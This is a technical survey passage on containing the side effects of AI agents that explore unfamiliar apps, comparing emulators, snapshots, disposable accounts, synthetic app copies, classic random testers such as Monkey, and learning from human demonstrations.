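The same researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, shows the agent what each command changed, and lets it restore an earlier state. Agents found and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. This works because every change passes through the user's own computer before it becomes final. But when an agent presses a button in the shared calendar, the provider's server usually makes the change at once, and the agent can reverse only what the provider allows.

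## Emulators, snapshots and disposable accounts

A developer can avoid depending on the agent to undo its own mistakes by containing the exploration before it starts.

| Containment | What it protects or restores | What stays at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | The owner's real phone or computer | Every account the agent signs in to, and everyone it can contact |
| Snapshot | The virtual device's settings, apps and local data | Data on servers, and messages that have already gone out |
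| Disposable account | Real people's events, contacts, payment cards and recommendations | Anyone outside the account whom the agent can write to or invite |
| Synthetic copy of the application | The real server and everyone who uses it | The accuracy of the app notes, if the copy behaves differently |

Developers often combine these, as Orsini and colleagues did with their test devices and disposable accounts.

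### What an emulator isolates

An emulated phone has its own storage and settings, so an agent that deletes files on the phone doesn't affect the host computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a set of 369 computer tasks for testing agents, uses virtual machines to protect the host from irreversible damage. Emulators can also run on a laptop. The phone tasks in *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024), which were designed for an emulator, need only 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space.

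The standard Android emulator simulates the phone line, so a text message sent from it never reaches a real phone. Emails and calendar invitations do reach their recipients, because the emulator normally shares its host's internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some test environments were connected to the internet even though their operators believed they were closed, so a developer should check that an environment is offline rather than assume it.

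Some functions need hardware that an emulator lacks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) divided the 116 *AndroidWorld* tasks among Pixel 7 phones, the standard emulator and cloud-hosted emulators. Tasks that needed real Bluetooth or an adjustable clock ran on the phones. Tasks with text messages or the camera ran on the standard emulator because the cloud-hosted ones couldn't support them. An agent that explores on a single emulator may therefore record that a Bluetooth or camera button is broken when it works on real phones.

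### A snapshot cycle, step by step

Loading a snapshot is like waking a phone from sleep, according to Android Developers' *Snapshots*, so the apps reopen where they were. For the nine colleagues' calendar, a cycle could go like this:

1. The developer installs the calendar on a virtual phone, signs in and saves a snapshot under a name.
2. A program loads the snapshot and prepares anything else the run needs. In *OSWorld*, a configuration file names the snapshot and lists the files to download and the applications to open. Xie, Zhang and colleagues preferred this to storing a snapshot for every task, which would have taken gigabytes each time.
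3. The agent explores.
4. The program copies the screenshots, logs and app notes to the host computer, because anything left on the virtual phone will disappear in the next step.
5. The program loads the named snapshot again.

By default, the Android emulator saves its state when it closes and loads that state the next time it starts. A developer who closes and reopens it will therefore get back whatever the agent left, including the silenced reminders. To avoid this, the developer has to load the named snapshot or turn off automatic saving. According to Android Developers, updating the emulator or changing the virtual phone's configuration makes its snapshots invalid, so the developer will have to prepare the phone again from time to time.

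*AndroidWorld* relies more on code that resets specific parts of the phone's state. Each task has its own code for preparing the phone, checking the result and cleaning up. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) gives clearing databases and adding required entries as examples of the preparation. Before each task, AndroidWorld also sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 so that anything involving dates behaves the same way in every run.

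Code like this resets only what its programmers thought of. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from errors, recreates 80 situations in which an earlier agent had gone wrong. Replaying the recorded actions worked for 65 of them. In the other 15, the same actions led to a different state, often because earlier tasks had left traces, such as a different order in a list of recently used apps. The designers rebuilt those 15 by hand and saved them as snapshots. An exploring agent that returns to an earlier state by replaying its actions can run into the same problem.

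The reset method also depends on the platform. Shen and colleagues revert Linux machines to a snapshot, restore a master copy of the Windows machine's storage, and clone fresh virtual Macs and iPhones. On Android, they reset the apps and the device with commands.

Asking the agent to clean up can be worthwhile even with a snapshot. Lee and colleagues had an agent write small tools for operating apps and tested them on an emulator that started from a saved snapshot. They still instructed the agent to change only data that belonged to the test and, for tools that switch Wi-Fi or airplane mode, to read the original setting and restore it afterwards. This keeps one test from disrupting the next, even without a full reset between them.

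### Time-travel testing

Snapshots can also help a program explore further. In 2020, Dong, Böhme and colleagues, in *Time-travel Testing of Android Apps*, described TimeMachine, a tester built on Monkey, the tool that sends random taps and swipes. Monkey often gets stuck. In a flashcard app, it opened a file browser and failed to get out within 5,000 actions. TimeMachine deals with this by returning to an earlier point, as a player reloads a saved game:

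1. It saves a snapshot of the app's first screen and starts sending random actions.
2. After each action, it identifies the screen by the structure of its controls, ignoring whatever is in the text boxes.
3. If the screen is new and reaching it ran code that had not run before, TimeMachine saves a snapshot of the whole virtual phone.
4. It decides that it is stuck after more than 200 actions on one screen, or when its last ten screens are mostly repeats or very common ones.
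5. It then loads the most promising snapshot and tries different actions from there.

To find the most promising snapshot, TimeMachine scores each screen with f = f₀ × (1 + r)^w × (1 - p)^(v - w). Here f₀ is the starting score, v is the number of visits, and w is the number of useful visits, meaning those that led to something interesting. Dong and colleagues set r and p to 0.1, so a useful visit raises the score by 10% and any other visit lowers it by 10%. A screen with ten visits, two of them useful, keeps about 52% of its starting score. TimeMachine averages these scores over screens up to three steps away to avoid returning to a promising screen surrounded by familiar ones.

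The researchers ran each tester for six hours per app, five times over, on a collection of 68 open-source apps.

| Tester | Share of code statements run | Different crashes found |
|---|---|---|
| TimeMachine | 54% | 199 |
| The same tester without time travel | 47% | 115 |
| Monkey, restarting the app when stuck | 47% | 45 |
| Sapienz | 51% | 121 |
| Stoat | 45% | 140 |
| Monkey | 44% | 48 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the time travel. Restarting the app was a poor substitute, raising Monkey's coverage by three percentage points and finding no more crashes. A restart returns the tester to the beginning but leaves old entries in the app's database. On 37 commercial apps, time travel increased the share of methods (named blocks of code) executed from 17% to 19%, about 900 more methods per app, and the number of crashes found from 183 to 281.

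Saving a snapshot took about ten seconds and used about one gigabyte, and restoring one took nine seconds. TimeMachine restored a snapshot about 51 times an hour on the open-source apps, so at nine seconds each, restoring would take nearly eight minutes of every hour. A language model can take several seconds to choose each action, so this delay would matter less to a computer-use agent than to a fast random tester.

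Dong and colleagues supplied no logins and created no accounts, and they acknowledge that TimeMachine doesn't restore the state of remote servers. In a signed-in account, restoring snapshots could multiply the side effects. Suppose an explorer saves a snapshot of the calendar's main screen, returns to it ten times and presses the paper plane icon each time. Each of the eight colleagues would receive ten emails, and every restore would erase the phone's record of the earlier presses. The explorer should therefore keep its record of tested controls outside the virtual phone and check it before every press.

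### Restoring the phone does not recall an invitation

The next table shows one restore of the calendar. Before the restore, the agent pressed "Clear", turned off reminders and invited an outside supplier. The calendar keeps a copy of the week's events on the phone but treats the server's copy as correct.

| Time | On the phone | On the server | The supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, snapshot saved | 14 events, reminders on | 14 events, nine members | Has received nothing |
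| 10:20, exploration ends | No events, reminders off | No events, ten members | Has an invitation |
| 10:30, snapshot restored | 14 events, reminders on | No events, ten members | Has an invitation |
| 10:31, calendar synchronises | No events, reminders on | No events, ten members | May be reading the calendar |

A developer who checked the phone at 10:30 would conclude that the restore had worked, but the events would vanish again a minute later. Synchronisation can also send old changes from the phone to the server. If someone saves a snapshot while a new event is waiting to upload, the phone may upload that event after every restore, and the server could end up with several copies.

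Login sessions cause similar mismatches. When a user signs in, the server usually gives the device a token, a code that identifies the user in later requests. The snapshot includes the token, so the agent doesn't have to sign in each time. But that token may have expired since, or the agent may have cancelled it by logging out during exploration. Some services also issue a new token whenever the device renews its session, and treat any reuse of the old one as a sign of theft. After a restore, the phone sends the old token, and the service may end the session. OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline* warns that one kind of Google token lasts only seven days unless the developer changes a setting, so a snapshot that relies on one could open on a login page a week later.

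Resetting the clock can break connections. Secure websites prove their identity with certificates that are valid only between two dates. On a phone set to October 2023, a certificate issued in 2026 isn't valid yet, so most online apps would refuse to connect. *AndroidWorld* avoids these problems because Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and can keep their data on the device. This choice makes its resets dependable but excludes apps like the shared calendar, for which resets are least effective.

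A developer can save the snapshot before signing in and have a program sign in on each run. Every run then gets a valid token, but the provider sees many new logins, which can look suspicious.

### What disposable accounts cost

Snapshots don't undo server-side changes, but with a disposable account those changes affect only invented data. OSWorld's guide tells researchers to register a blank Google account instead of using their own, to avoid messing up their personal workspace. The agent can still reach real people from a disposable account. The developer should leave out payment cards, fill the contact list with addresses they control, and block public posting if possible.

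Many services make it hard to create accounts in bulk. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain services* describes verification by text message or by checking the phone itself. If Google decides that a phone has been used for too many verifications, it suggests using another device, such as a friend's.

Keeping the account open can be harder than creating it. OSWorld reports that Google may ask for a phone code when a virtual machine signs in, or may refuse the login. If it refuses, the only remedy is to reset the password from the device that created the account. According to the guide, there is no permanent solution, and it recommends against changing devices or IP addresses often. That is hard for anyone who starts a new virtual machine for every run. Researchers can't easily share an account either, since one person's reset could disrupt another's test.

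Eight of *OSWorld*'s 369 tasks use Google Drive, and researchers are allowed to skip them because of persistent problems. Lee and colleagues dropped apps that remote servers control. Published results therefore cover apps with local data better than the online services where exploration can do the most harm.

Terms of service are another obstacle. Facebook, for example, allows each person only one personal account, under the name they use in everyday life. Many other services prohibit automated use. A provider that detects a disposable account may close it during the exploration and block other accounts that share its phone number. Some payment services and business applications offer test modes, which avoid the problem. Where none exists, the developer can ask the provider for permission.

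A new account is also empty, and much of GitLab, for example, stays hidden until somebody creates a project. A developer can fill the calendar with invented events and create eight more accounts as colleagues. If the agent then pressed the paper plane icon, the emails would go to eight test inboxes. But some screens depend on things that are harder to invent, such as a verified identity, a paid subscription or a disputed payment. App notes from a disposable account will probably omit those screens, some of which contain the application's most consequential controls.

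### Facebook's bots on its real infrastructure

A provider can isolate test accounts more thoroughly than an outsider can, because it controls the server. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a Facebook system in which bots use test accounts on the company's real infrastructure. A friend request from one bot to another runs through the same server code as a real person's. The simplest bots in such a system explore by choosing actions at random. Others learn by trial and error to behave like scammers, so that Facebook can look for ways to obstruct them.

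Facebook's privacy rules separate the bots from real users, and an extra layer of software controls what each bot can see and do. Read-only bots may look at the real social network, but bots that write need stricter isolation, which Facebook provides partly by generating large artificial networks for them. Fetching a message for the first time may have the side effect of marking it as read, so Ahlgren and colleagues count that step as an action and deny it to read-only bots. They also keep the bots out of the company's usage figures and try to prevent them from overloading the live service.

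The bots can reveal faults that a single test account would miss. Ahlgren and colleagues found that up to 25% of Facebook's most damaging bugs arose from interactions between users. An exploring agent also needs other accounts on its team, because the calendar's paper plane icon has no visible effect when the team has only one member.

However, WW's bots call the server's code directly instead of clicking buttons. A computer-use agent would need the same isolation behind the ordinary screen. The paper also describes a design without testing how well the isolation holds. Outsiders can't build such a system for someone else's service, but the nine colleagues' employer commissioned the calendar and could ask its programmers for a test team on the real server. If the server refused to send that team's emails and invitations to anyone outside it, the agent could safely try all five controls and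 see what they really do.

### Synthetic copies of applications

Other developers do without the real server. In *ScaleWoB*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build imitations of well-known apps, such as Gmail, Reddit and Spotify. Each imitation is a web page that keeps all its data in the browser, so an agent can "pay" for a hotel or delete a mailbox without affecting anything outside it. Two commands, one to erase the stored data and one to reload the page, restore the original state.

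The coding agent starts from public information about an app, such as its visual style and main features, with screenshots if available. It writes a design document, builds the app, reviews its own work and repeats the process, 15 times for one video app. Another step adds richer data, tasks and code that checks whether an agent has completed them. A test agent then tries every task, and human experts examine the failures to see whether the agent or the imitation app caused them. Liu, Ye and colleagues checked all 63 apps and 120 tasks in the published set by hand.

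To see whether the imitations were realistic, they also tested five agents on 20 tasks in 17 real apps. The agents ranked in the same order on the real apps as in ScaleWoB, which is informative because *AndroidWorld* ranks them quite differently. The last column below covers the 74 ScaleWoB tasks that all five agents attempted.

| Agent | Success in *AndroidWorld* | Success in ScaleWoB |
|---|---|---|
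| Seed-1.8 | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | At least 69.7%, based on an older Gemini | 45.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| MAI-UI | 70.7% | 31.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 71.6% | 14.9% |

GUI-Owl-1.5 has the highest score in *AndroidWorld* and the lowest in ScaleWoB. The check is small, but it suggests that the imitations are difficult in some of the same ways as real apps. It doesn't test whether a button does the same thing in the imitation as in the original, which matters more for exploration.

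An imitation can teach an agent only what its builder knew. A coding agent building a copy of the calendar from screenshots would see a button labelled "Clear" near a search box and probably program it to empty the box. App notes from the copy would then be wrong about the real calendar. The employer could prevent this by giving the coding agent the calendar's specification or source code. But an employer with the source code could run the real application on a private server, as Nica and colleagues did with GitLab, and would not need an imitation.

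ScaleWoB provides screenshots but no accessibility tree, so an agent can't practise reading a control's name before pressing it. It also covers one app at a time, which leaves out effects between apps, such as a calendar invitation arriving in an email app.

### Learned simulators

A learned simulator replaces the application's code with a model trained on recorded screens and actions. When the agent presses a button, the model generates the screen that should come next. SeerGuard's model does this for a single step, predicting the next screen in words to check whether a press is safe. A model that continued for many steps could let an agent explore an entire simulated application with no risk to anyone.

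Most of the available measurements cover single steps. SeerGuard's model and the best one Shi and colleagues tested each gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions about the next screen. Exploration takes many steps, so errors accumulate. If a simulator got each screen right 95% of the time, independently, the chance of ten correct screens in a row would be 60%, and the chance of 50 would be 8%.

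The simulator also has to track application state that isn't on the screen. If the agent creates an event and then visits ten other pages, the event should still be there when it returns. ScaleWoB's imitations do this reliably because ordinary code stores the event, whereas a model that generates screens has to retain it from one screen to the next.

A more basic problem is that the simulator, like an imitation built from screenshots, would probably get "Clear" wrong in an unfamiliar application. It could reproduce the real effect if its training data included someone pressing "Clear" in this calendar, but that person would have needed a safe place to press it.

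## What automated software testing learned about random clicking

Software testers have long used programs that press an application's controls without knowing what the controls do. The usual aim is to find crashes before customers encounter them, and the programs can run all night. These tools are the closest precedent for agents that explore new applications. Researchers have measured how much of an application the tools reach, and testers have had to find ways to stop them from messaging strangers or logging themselves out.

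### Monkey, DroidBot and Crawljax

Monkey comes with Android's developer tools and is the simplest of the three. The developer chooses a number of events, and Monkey sends that many random taps, swipes and key presses, including the keys that start and end phone calls. It taps without locating the controls, so it hits large buttons more often than small ones, and many of its taps land on blank space. In the nine colleagues' calendar, it might miss a small paper plane icon for a long time and press a large "Clear" button repeatedly. According to Google's manual, it sends events to every app on the device unless the developer restricts it, and it leaves the device in whatever state the last event produced. Running it again with the same seed (the number from which it generates its random choices) repeats the same sequence of events, which helps a developer reproduce a crash.

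DroidBot maps an app's screens as it explores. It reads the list of controls on the current screen, operates one it hasn't tried, and records which screen follows. When it runs out of untried controls, it follows a known route to a screen that still has some, or restarts the app if there is none. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Xplore*, used a tool based on DroidBot to explore 207 apps and produce training data for agents. They had people explore another 105 popular apps because automated tools don't behave much like real users.

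Crawljax, which dates from 2008, explores websites whose pages change without loading a new address. It opens the site in a browser, clicks an element such as a link or button, and compares the page's structure before and after. If the structure has changed enough, Crawljax adds a new state to its map and continues from there. To return to an earlier state, it reloads the first page and repeats the clicks that led there, which also repeats any side effects of those clicks.

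### How much random pressing reaches

Monkey did surprisingly well against more sophisticated tools. *Automated Test Input Generation for Android* (Choudhary, Gorla and Orso, 2015) compared it with several research tools on open-source apps. Monkey ran the most code on average and found the most failures, although it ran less than half of the code.

Those apps were fairly simple. In *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, a 2016 follow-up with the same main title, Zeng, Li and colleagues tried Monkey on a more complex app, WeChat. Tencent's messaging app also handles payments, shopping and taxi orders, and it had 607 screens at the time. They ran Monkey five times for 18 hours each, with an event every half second, or about 130,000 events per run. On average, Monkey executed 19.5% of the lines of code and reached 10.3% of the screens, or about 63.

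Monkey spent 43% of its time on four screens. To leave one of them, it had to hit one of three small buttons. It also moved back and forth between two screens, opening a list of contacts with a "+" button and eventually leaving it with the back arrow.

Zeng and colleagues then built a tool that taps only on actual controls. It gives priority to controls it hasn't tried, then those that have led to another screen, then those that have changed the current one. In the same 18 hours it ran 30.6% of the code and reached 28.7% of the screens. This ranking suits testing, but it also makes the tool more likely to press a control again if an earlier press visibly changed something.

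*An Empirical Study of Android Test Generation Tools in Industrial Cases* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested six tools on 68 popular apps, with three hours per run. The table shows the average share of screens that Monkey and DroidBot reached in some of these apps.

| App | Monkey | DroidBot | Best of the six tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Hairstyles (four screens) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instagram | 25% | 30% | 30% |
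| Google Calendar | 22% | 9% | 22% |
| Gmail | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| YouTube | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| Messenger | 5% | 1% | 9% |

Monkey had the highest share, or tied for it, in 35 of the 68 apps. Speed is probably part of the reason, since Monkey doesn't stop to read the screen. In *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, a 2017 paper by much of the same WeChat team, Zheng, Li and colleagues made their own tool send about twice as many events per hour. It then took at most three hours to reach the coverage that had previously taken 12.

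An agent that takes several seconds to choose each action can't try as many actions as a random clicking tool, so it has to choose better ones. The low figures for large apps suggest there is plenty of room to do so.

### What random pressing misses

Some of the app screens that an exploring agent misses matter little, even if it misses most of them, because few people, if any, use those screens. Zheng, Li and colleagues examined 439 WeChat screens that their faster tool had not reached. On the day they checked, 173 of those screens were not opened by any of more than 200 million users, mostly because the screens belonged to old features or ones that Tencent hadn't released yet.

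The second-largest group of missed screens appeared only when the account was in a particular state. Many more, judging by their names, could be reached by paying for things with WeChat's wallet. The researchers had kept the tool away from payments as a precaution, which accounts for some of the gap.

Other functions need input that a random tool is unlikely to produce. Ordering a taxi requires a valid address, and signing up requires a real phone number or email address. Zeng and colleagues carried out such actions by hand and also sent messages to the test account from other accounts. All this raised the share of code that ran from 30.6% to only 33.3%. They say the messages had little effect because most of the code for interactions between users runs on WeChat's servers, which the measurement didn't cover.

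Another reason not to treat coverage as a measure of side effects is that sending a second message may run no new code on the phone, but another person still receives it.

### Side effects and precautions

During the WeChat experiments, Zeng and colleagues noticed that the app had sent messages to friends' accounts and that nobody had replied. They don't say whether those accounts belonged to real people. In one chat, tapping a "Call failed" entry added another. The tool treated the longer list as a new state and kept tapping.

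The 2017 tests used the same live servers as WeChat's ordinary users. Zheng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could have added nearby strangers as friends and sent them money, though they don't report that it did. They used newly registered accounts with no bank card attached, and tested payments separately on a mock server that contained only test accounts. They also let developers list buttons that the tool must not press. The list was meant to prevent repetition such as the "Call failed" taps, but it could also include a button for sending money.

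To limit side effects, Wang, Li and colleagues left out apps that need sensitive information, such as banking apps, and apps tied to real-world services, such as taxi apps. Comparisons of testing tools are therefore weakest for the apps in which a wrong press does the most harm.

Google runs an automatic crawler on apps that developers upload to its store. In *Use a pre-launch report to identify issues*, Google advises developers to create a test account for the crawler instead of supplying official credentials. The test devices can't make purchases, which Google warns may limit testing of apps that charge for some of their functions. According to Google's description of the tool behind the crawler, it can also enter text that the developer chose beforehand.

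Advertisements need their own precautions because a program that taps on them can earn fraudulent revenue for the app's owner. Google's guide to its test devices recommends showing test ads instead of real ones. For developers who must use real ads, the guide lists the devices' IP addresses so that advertising companies can ignore the traffic. An agent exploring from an ordinary office connection has no published address, so its taps look like a customer's.

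After each run, Google resets its physical devices and deletes the virtual ones, but this doesn't remove what the crawler created on the app's own server.

Website testers commonly use exclusion lists. Crawljax lets them name elements it must not click, for example by their text, so a tester can rule out "Log out" and "Delete". The manual for skipfish, a program that scans websites for security flaws, explains how to exclude a logout address. It also warns that any security testing can disrupt a site and advises using a test copy where possible.

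A scanner that follows a logout link may reach only public pages from then on. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) describes how another scanner, w3af, missed a security flaw on a conference website's comment page because it logged out before testing that page. The researchers still allowed logging out in their comparison, partly because a scanner that never logs out never tests the site as a guest. An exclusion list for an exploring agent has a similar drawback, though a developer can recover the guest view by running a separate exploration without signing in.

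### Inferring hidden changes by repeating a request

Doupé and colleagues built a scanner to detect changes in a web application's state, which it cannot observe directly. They define state as anything that influences how the server's code runs, whether it is in a database, a file or memory. If the scanner sends exactly the same request twice and gets different pages, the state must have changed in between.

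The scanner follows one link or submits one form at a time, and assumes that the state is unchanged until a repeated request gives a different result. It then has to work out which of the intervening requests was responsible. It gives each one this score and picks the highest:

score = 1 − (1 − (c + 1)/(s + 1))² + b/(d + 1)

Here s is the number of times the scanner has made the request, c is how often it has identified that request as the cause of a state change, and d is the number of requests made since. The bonus b is 0.2 for a POST request and 0.1 for a GET request, because POST requests are more likely to change the state. The score is therefore higher for recent requests, POST requests and those that have changed the state before.

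Suppose the scanner explores a private copy of the shared calendar. It opens the members page, then the settings, sends an invitation, returns to the main calendar and opens the members page again. The members page now has a new "Withdraw invitation" link. The scanner had already opened the settings and the main calendar several times without any sign of a change.

| Request between the two visits | Times made (s) | Previous changes (c) | Requests since (d) | Score |
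|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the settings (GET) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Send the invitation (POST) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Open the main calendar (GET) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

The scanner correctly picks the invitation. The score is only a heuristic, but further scanning tends to correct its mistakes. If the scanner had picked the settings page instead, that page's score would have fallen each time the scanner reopened it without causing a change.

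The scanner compares the links and forms on a page and ignores the rest of the text. It also groups pages with similar links, because otherwise it would treat every week in an endless calendar as a new page. It could therefore miss the effect of "Clear" if it grouped an empty week with a full one. It would also miss the effect of pressing the paper plane icon unless some page, such as an activity log, gained a link as a result.

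Doupé and colleagues tested the scanner on private copies of eight web applications, and in each one it ran more of the application's code than three other programs did. The fairest comparison is with w3af, because both used the same components to find security flaws. In an old version of the forum software phpBB, the new scanner ran 38% more code than a simple page downloader, while w3af ran 1% more. In a later version of WordPress, the figures were 10% and 9%. Tracking the state evidently helps much more in some applications than in others.

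In the same experiment, skipfish kept altering a page on the conference site, classified the resulting changes as random, and skipped its checks there. Exploring agents that tolerate small differences between screens could also misclassify their own side effects as noise.

### What an exploring agent could copy

An agent could compare a few pages that are safe to read, such as the members list, the settings and any activity log, before and after pressing a control. If it presses only one control between readings and nobody else is using the application, it doesn't need a score to identify what caused a change.

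The main drawback is the time this takes. Reading three pages after each of 500 presses adds 1,500 readings. Checking after every tenth press reduces this to 150, but any of the ten presses could then have caused a change, and the agent might repeat a harmful one before it notices. A reasonable compromise is to check whenever a press seems to have done nothing, since AppAgent's second version and GUI-explorer record nothing about such presses.

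The agent could also explore in the same order as the scanner, leaving links that seem likely to change the state until last. It would still reach the riskier controls eventually, unless the developer told it to stop first.

The method works poorly when other people are using the application. Doupé and colleagues warn against using their scanner on a public site because other users' changes would interfere with it. They removed the list of recently active users from two forums because it changed over time. In the shared calendar, a colleague might add an event between two readings.

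The scanner's way of recovering from a change is harder for an agent to copy. When the scanner tests a request that changes the application's state, it first tries to undo the change with other requests and checks whether that worked. If it didn't, the scanner resets the whole application and repeats the earlier requests. An agent working in a real account can try to undo a change, but it can't reset the application.

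### How agents differ from testing tools

Testers usually own the software or run a private copy, so they can reset the server or replace its payment system. Tencent could build a mock server for WeChat because WeChat is its own product. An exploring agent usually works in someone else's service and often in an account that a real person relies on.

Software testing and agent exploration also have different aims. Monkey stops by default when an app crashes, because developers use it to find crashes. Some testers also look for unusual states on purpose. *EvoCrawl* (Guo, 2023) describes a scanner that searches for sequences of actions that change a web application's state, because some security flaws appear only in certain states. An unusual state on a test server can reveal a fault that the owner will fix, but in a person's account it may only leave them with a problem, and the agent's developer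 may be unable to fix the service.

A language model presses far fewer controls than a random tester. AppAgent stops after 40 steps per goal, while Monkey sent about 130,000 events in each WeChat run. A model can also read a label such as "Send money" and leave the control alone, whereas Monkey taps without reading anything. Both differences should reduce accidental presses.

A language model is much better than a random tester at completing a procedure once it starts. Suppose that ordering a taxi takes five correct presses in a row, on screens with 20 controls each. A tool that picks controls at random would find the right sequence about once in 3.2 million attempts, and the form would still reject a meaningless address. A model that chooses correctly 90% of the time would succeed in 59% of attempts, and it can type an address that a driver could find. The input checks that protect other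 people from most random testers therefore offer little protection from an agent that fills in forms properly.

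## Human demonstrations compared with self-directed exploration

A developer who lets an agent explore an application risks side effects to get notes about the app. People can also supply notes by letting the agent watch them work or by writing down what the controls do. Exploration is worth the risk only if its notes help and the alternatives would help less or cost too much.

### AppAgent with four kinds of preparation

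Zhang and colleagues tested AppAgent on 45 tasks in nine apps, comparing notes the agent took while exploring on its own with notes it took while watching a person. When it watched a person, it took notes only on the controls that the person used. The researchers also tested handwritten notes to show the best that notes could achieve.

| Source of the notes | Tasks completed | Score for the final screen | Steps per completed task |
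|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 22 (48.9%) | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own exploration | 33 (73.3%) | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Watching people | 38 (84.4%) | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Written by hand | 43 (95.6%) | 5.5 | 5.5 |

With so few tasks, chance could explain the gap between exploring and watching. If both kinds of notes were equally good, a difference of at least five tasks would still appear about 30% of the time. Exploration also scored higher on the final screen measure, which gives partial credit to an agent that stops close to its goal. The other gaps are more convincing. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between exploration and no notes about 3% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between exploration and handwritten notes less than 1% of the time.

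The researchers counted a task as failed after ten steps, which favours any notes that shorten the route. They left the photo editor Lightroom out of the table because it is hard to say when an edit is complete. Instead, they asked people to rank the edited photos from first to third. Handwritten notes got an average rank of 1.75, notes from watching people 2.0, and no notes 2.3. This comparison didn't include notes from exploration.

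The agent used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which failed more than half of the tasks without notes, so there was a lot of room for notes to improve its results. The experiment is good evidence that notes helped a model of that ability, but it provides little evidence of how much they would help a current model.

### A newer model's own notes

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a test with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their main subject was DroidTool, a system in which a model writes small programs for operating apps, but they also tested an agent that used only the screen and had notes from its own exploration. Before the test, that agent carried out three fixed tasks in each app:

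1. It opened the app, got past any welcome screens and inspected the main screen.
2. It changed one safe, reversible setting and checked on screen that the change had worked.
3. It found the main kind of item that people manage in the app, such as a note, then listed, created, edited and deleted one with a name unique to that run.

The model then turned the records of these runs into a guide for each app, with up to eight procedures. It was told to include a procedure only if the agent had completed it and seen the result on screen, but it could use failed attempts in a general description of the app. The guide also listed controls that might send, delete, share or buy something, so a later agent could get a warning about a control the explorer had never pressed.

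This design is cautious, but the third task could still affect other people if the agent carried it out in a real account, for example in a messaging app, where the main kind of item is a message.

The notes didn't help overall. The table shows average success over three runs of 335 tasks. B-MoCA is a set of everyday phone tasks, and the MobileSafetyBench scores combine safety with success.

| Benchmark | Without notes | With the agent's own notes |
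|---|---|---|
| *AndroidWorld* | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| B-MoCA | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| *MobileSafetyBench* | 75.7% | 71.3% |
| All tasks | 74.7% | 71.4% |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points without notes and 3.3 points with them. If the notes made no difference, an overall gap of 3.3 points would appear roughly one time in four. The notes may have slightly hurt performance, since all three averages fell, but three runs are too few to tell. The runs do make a gain like AppAgent's 24 points very unlikely for this model in these apps.

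Results varied by app and task. In Markor, a note-taking app, the guide explained how to create and save a note, and the agent completed a task that it often failed without the guide. In the phone's settings, though, the agent completed an average of 10.3 of 15 *AndroidWorld* tasks, down from 13. On the risky tasks in *MobileSafetyBench*, its safety score fell from 68.7% to 64.0%, a difference of only two or three tasks out of 50. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent that is better at completing tasks can also be worse at refusing unsafe ones.

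Gemini likely showed no gain partly because it already knew how to use most of these apps. Three tasks per app are also probably too few to reveal much. Exploration helped far more in MiniWord, where the model had completed no tasks without it. A developer should therefore check how well the agent works without notes before letting it explore. If it already completes most tasks, exploration adds risk for little or no benefit.

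### From a recording to reusable steps

An agent that learns from a demonstration has to work out what the person did and which parts of it apply to other tasks. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a typical process:

1. **Recording.** A program saves a video of the screen, the person's clicks and typing, and any available information from the accessibility tree.
2. **Turning clicks into steps.** The program groups the raw events into actions, such as a click or a drag, and links each one to a picture of the screen. A click's position means little by itself, but the tree may show that the person clicked a button named "Invite".
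3. **Generalising.** A model studies the recording, goes back to any unclear moments and writes instructions. It replaces details such as a client's address with a description of what belongs there, and keeps the order of the steps and the checks that confirm success.

The model writes the instructions without trying them out, so only the person presses any controls during this process. When the agent later receives a task, it gets the instructions but not the recording.

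Systems differ in how closely the agent follows the person's demonstration. *Instruction Agent* (2025) describes an agent that strictly follows the steps of a single demonstration, partly because a user's configuration can make another route produce a different result. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) describes procedures meant to still work when the layout changes or an unexpected dialog appears.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes an intermediate approach. Its system divides a recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a sign that it is complete and a description of the actions without screen coordinates. The agent sees a checklist of all the subtasks but the details of only the current one. When the recording and the live screen differ, the agent is supposed to rely on the screen.

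### How much one recording helps

The *Work2Skill* team made 350 recordings, one for each test task, averaging about a minute and a half. Of the tasks, 64 come from MyPCBench, which covers personal and office work that depends on the user's circumstances, and 286 come from a revised version of OSWorld. The team also changed details of the MyPCBench tasks, such as a flight's destination and date, and reused the instructions from the original recordings.

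| Tasks | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with instructions | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPCBench | 23.4% | 48.4% | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| MyPCBench with changed details | 37.5% | 46.9% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| OSWorld | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

Some of these gains are small, such as Claude's gain of four tasks out of 286 on OSWorld. But two smaller Qwen models also improved on all three sets, and that consistency is stronger evidence than any single row. Demonstrations evidently can help models that are already capable, at least when the task depends on something the user's request leaves out. The paper's example, "submit my reimbursement", doesn't specify which company website to use or which receipts to attach. An agent could try every button on that website without learning which receipts the employer expects.

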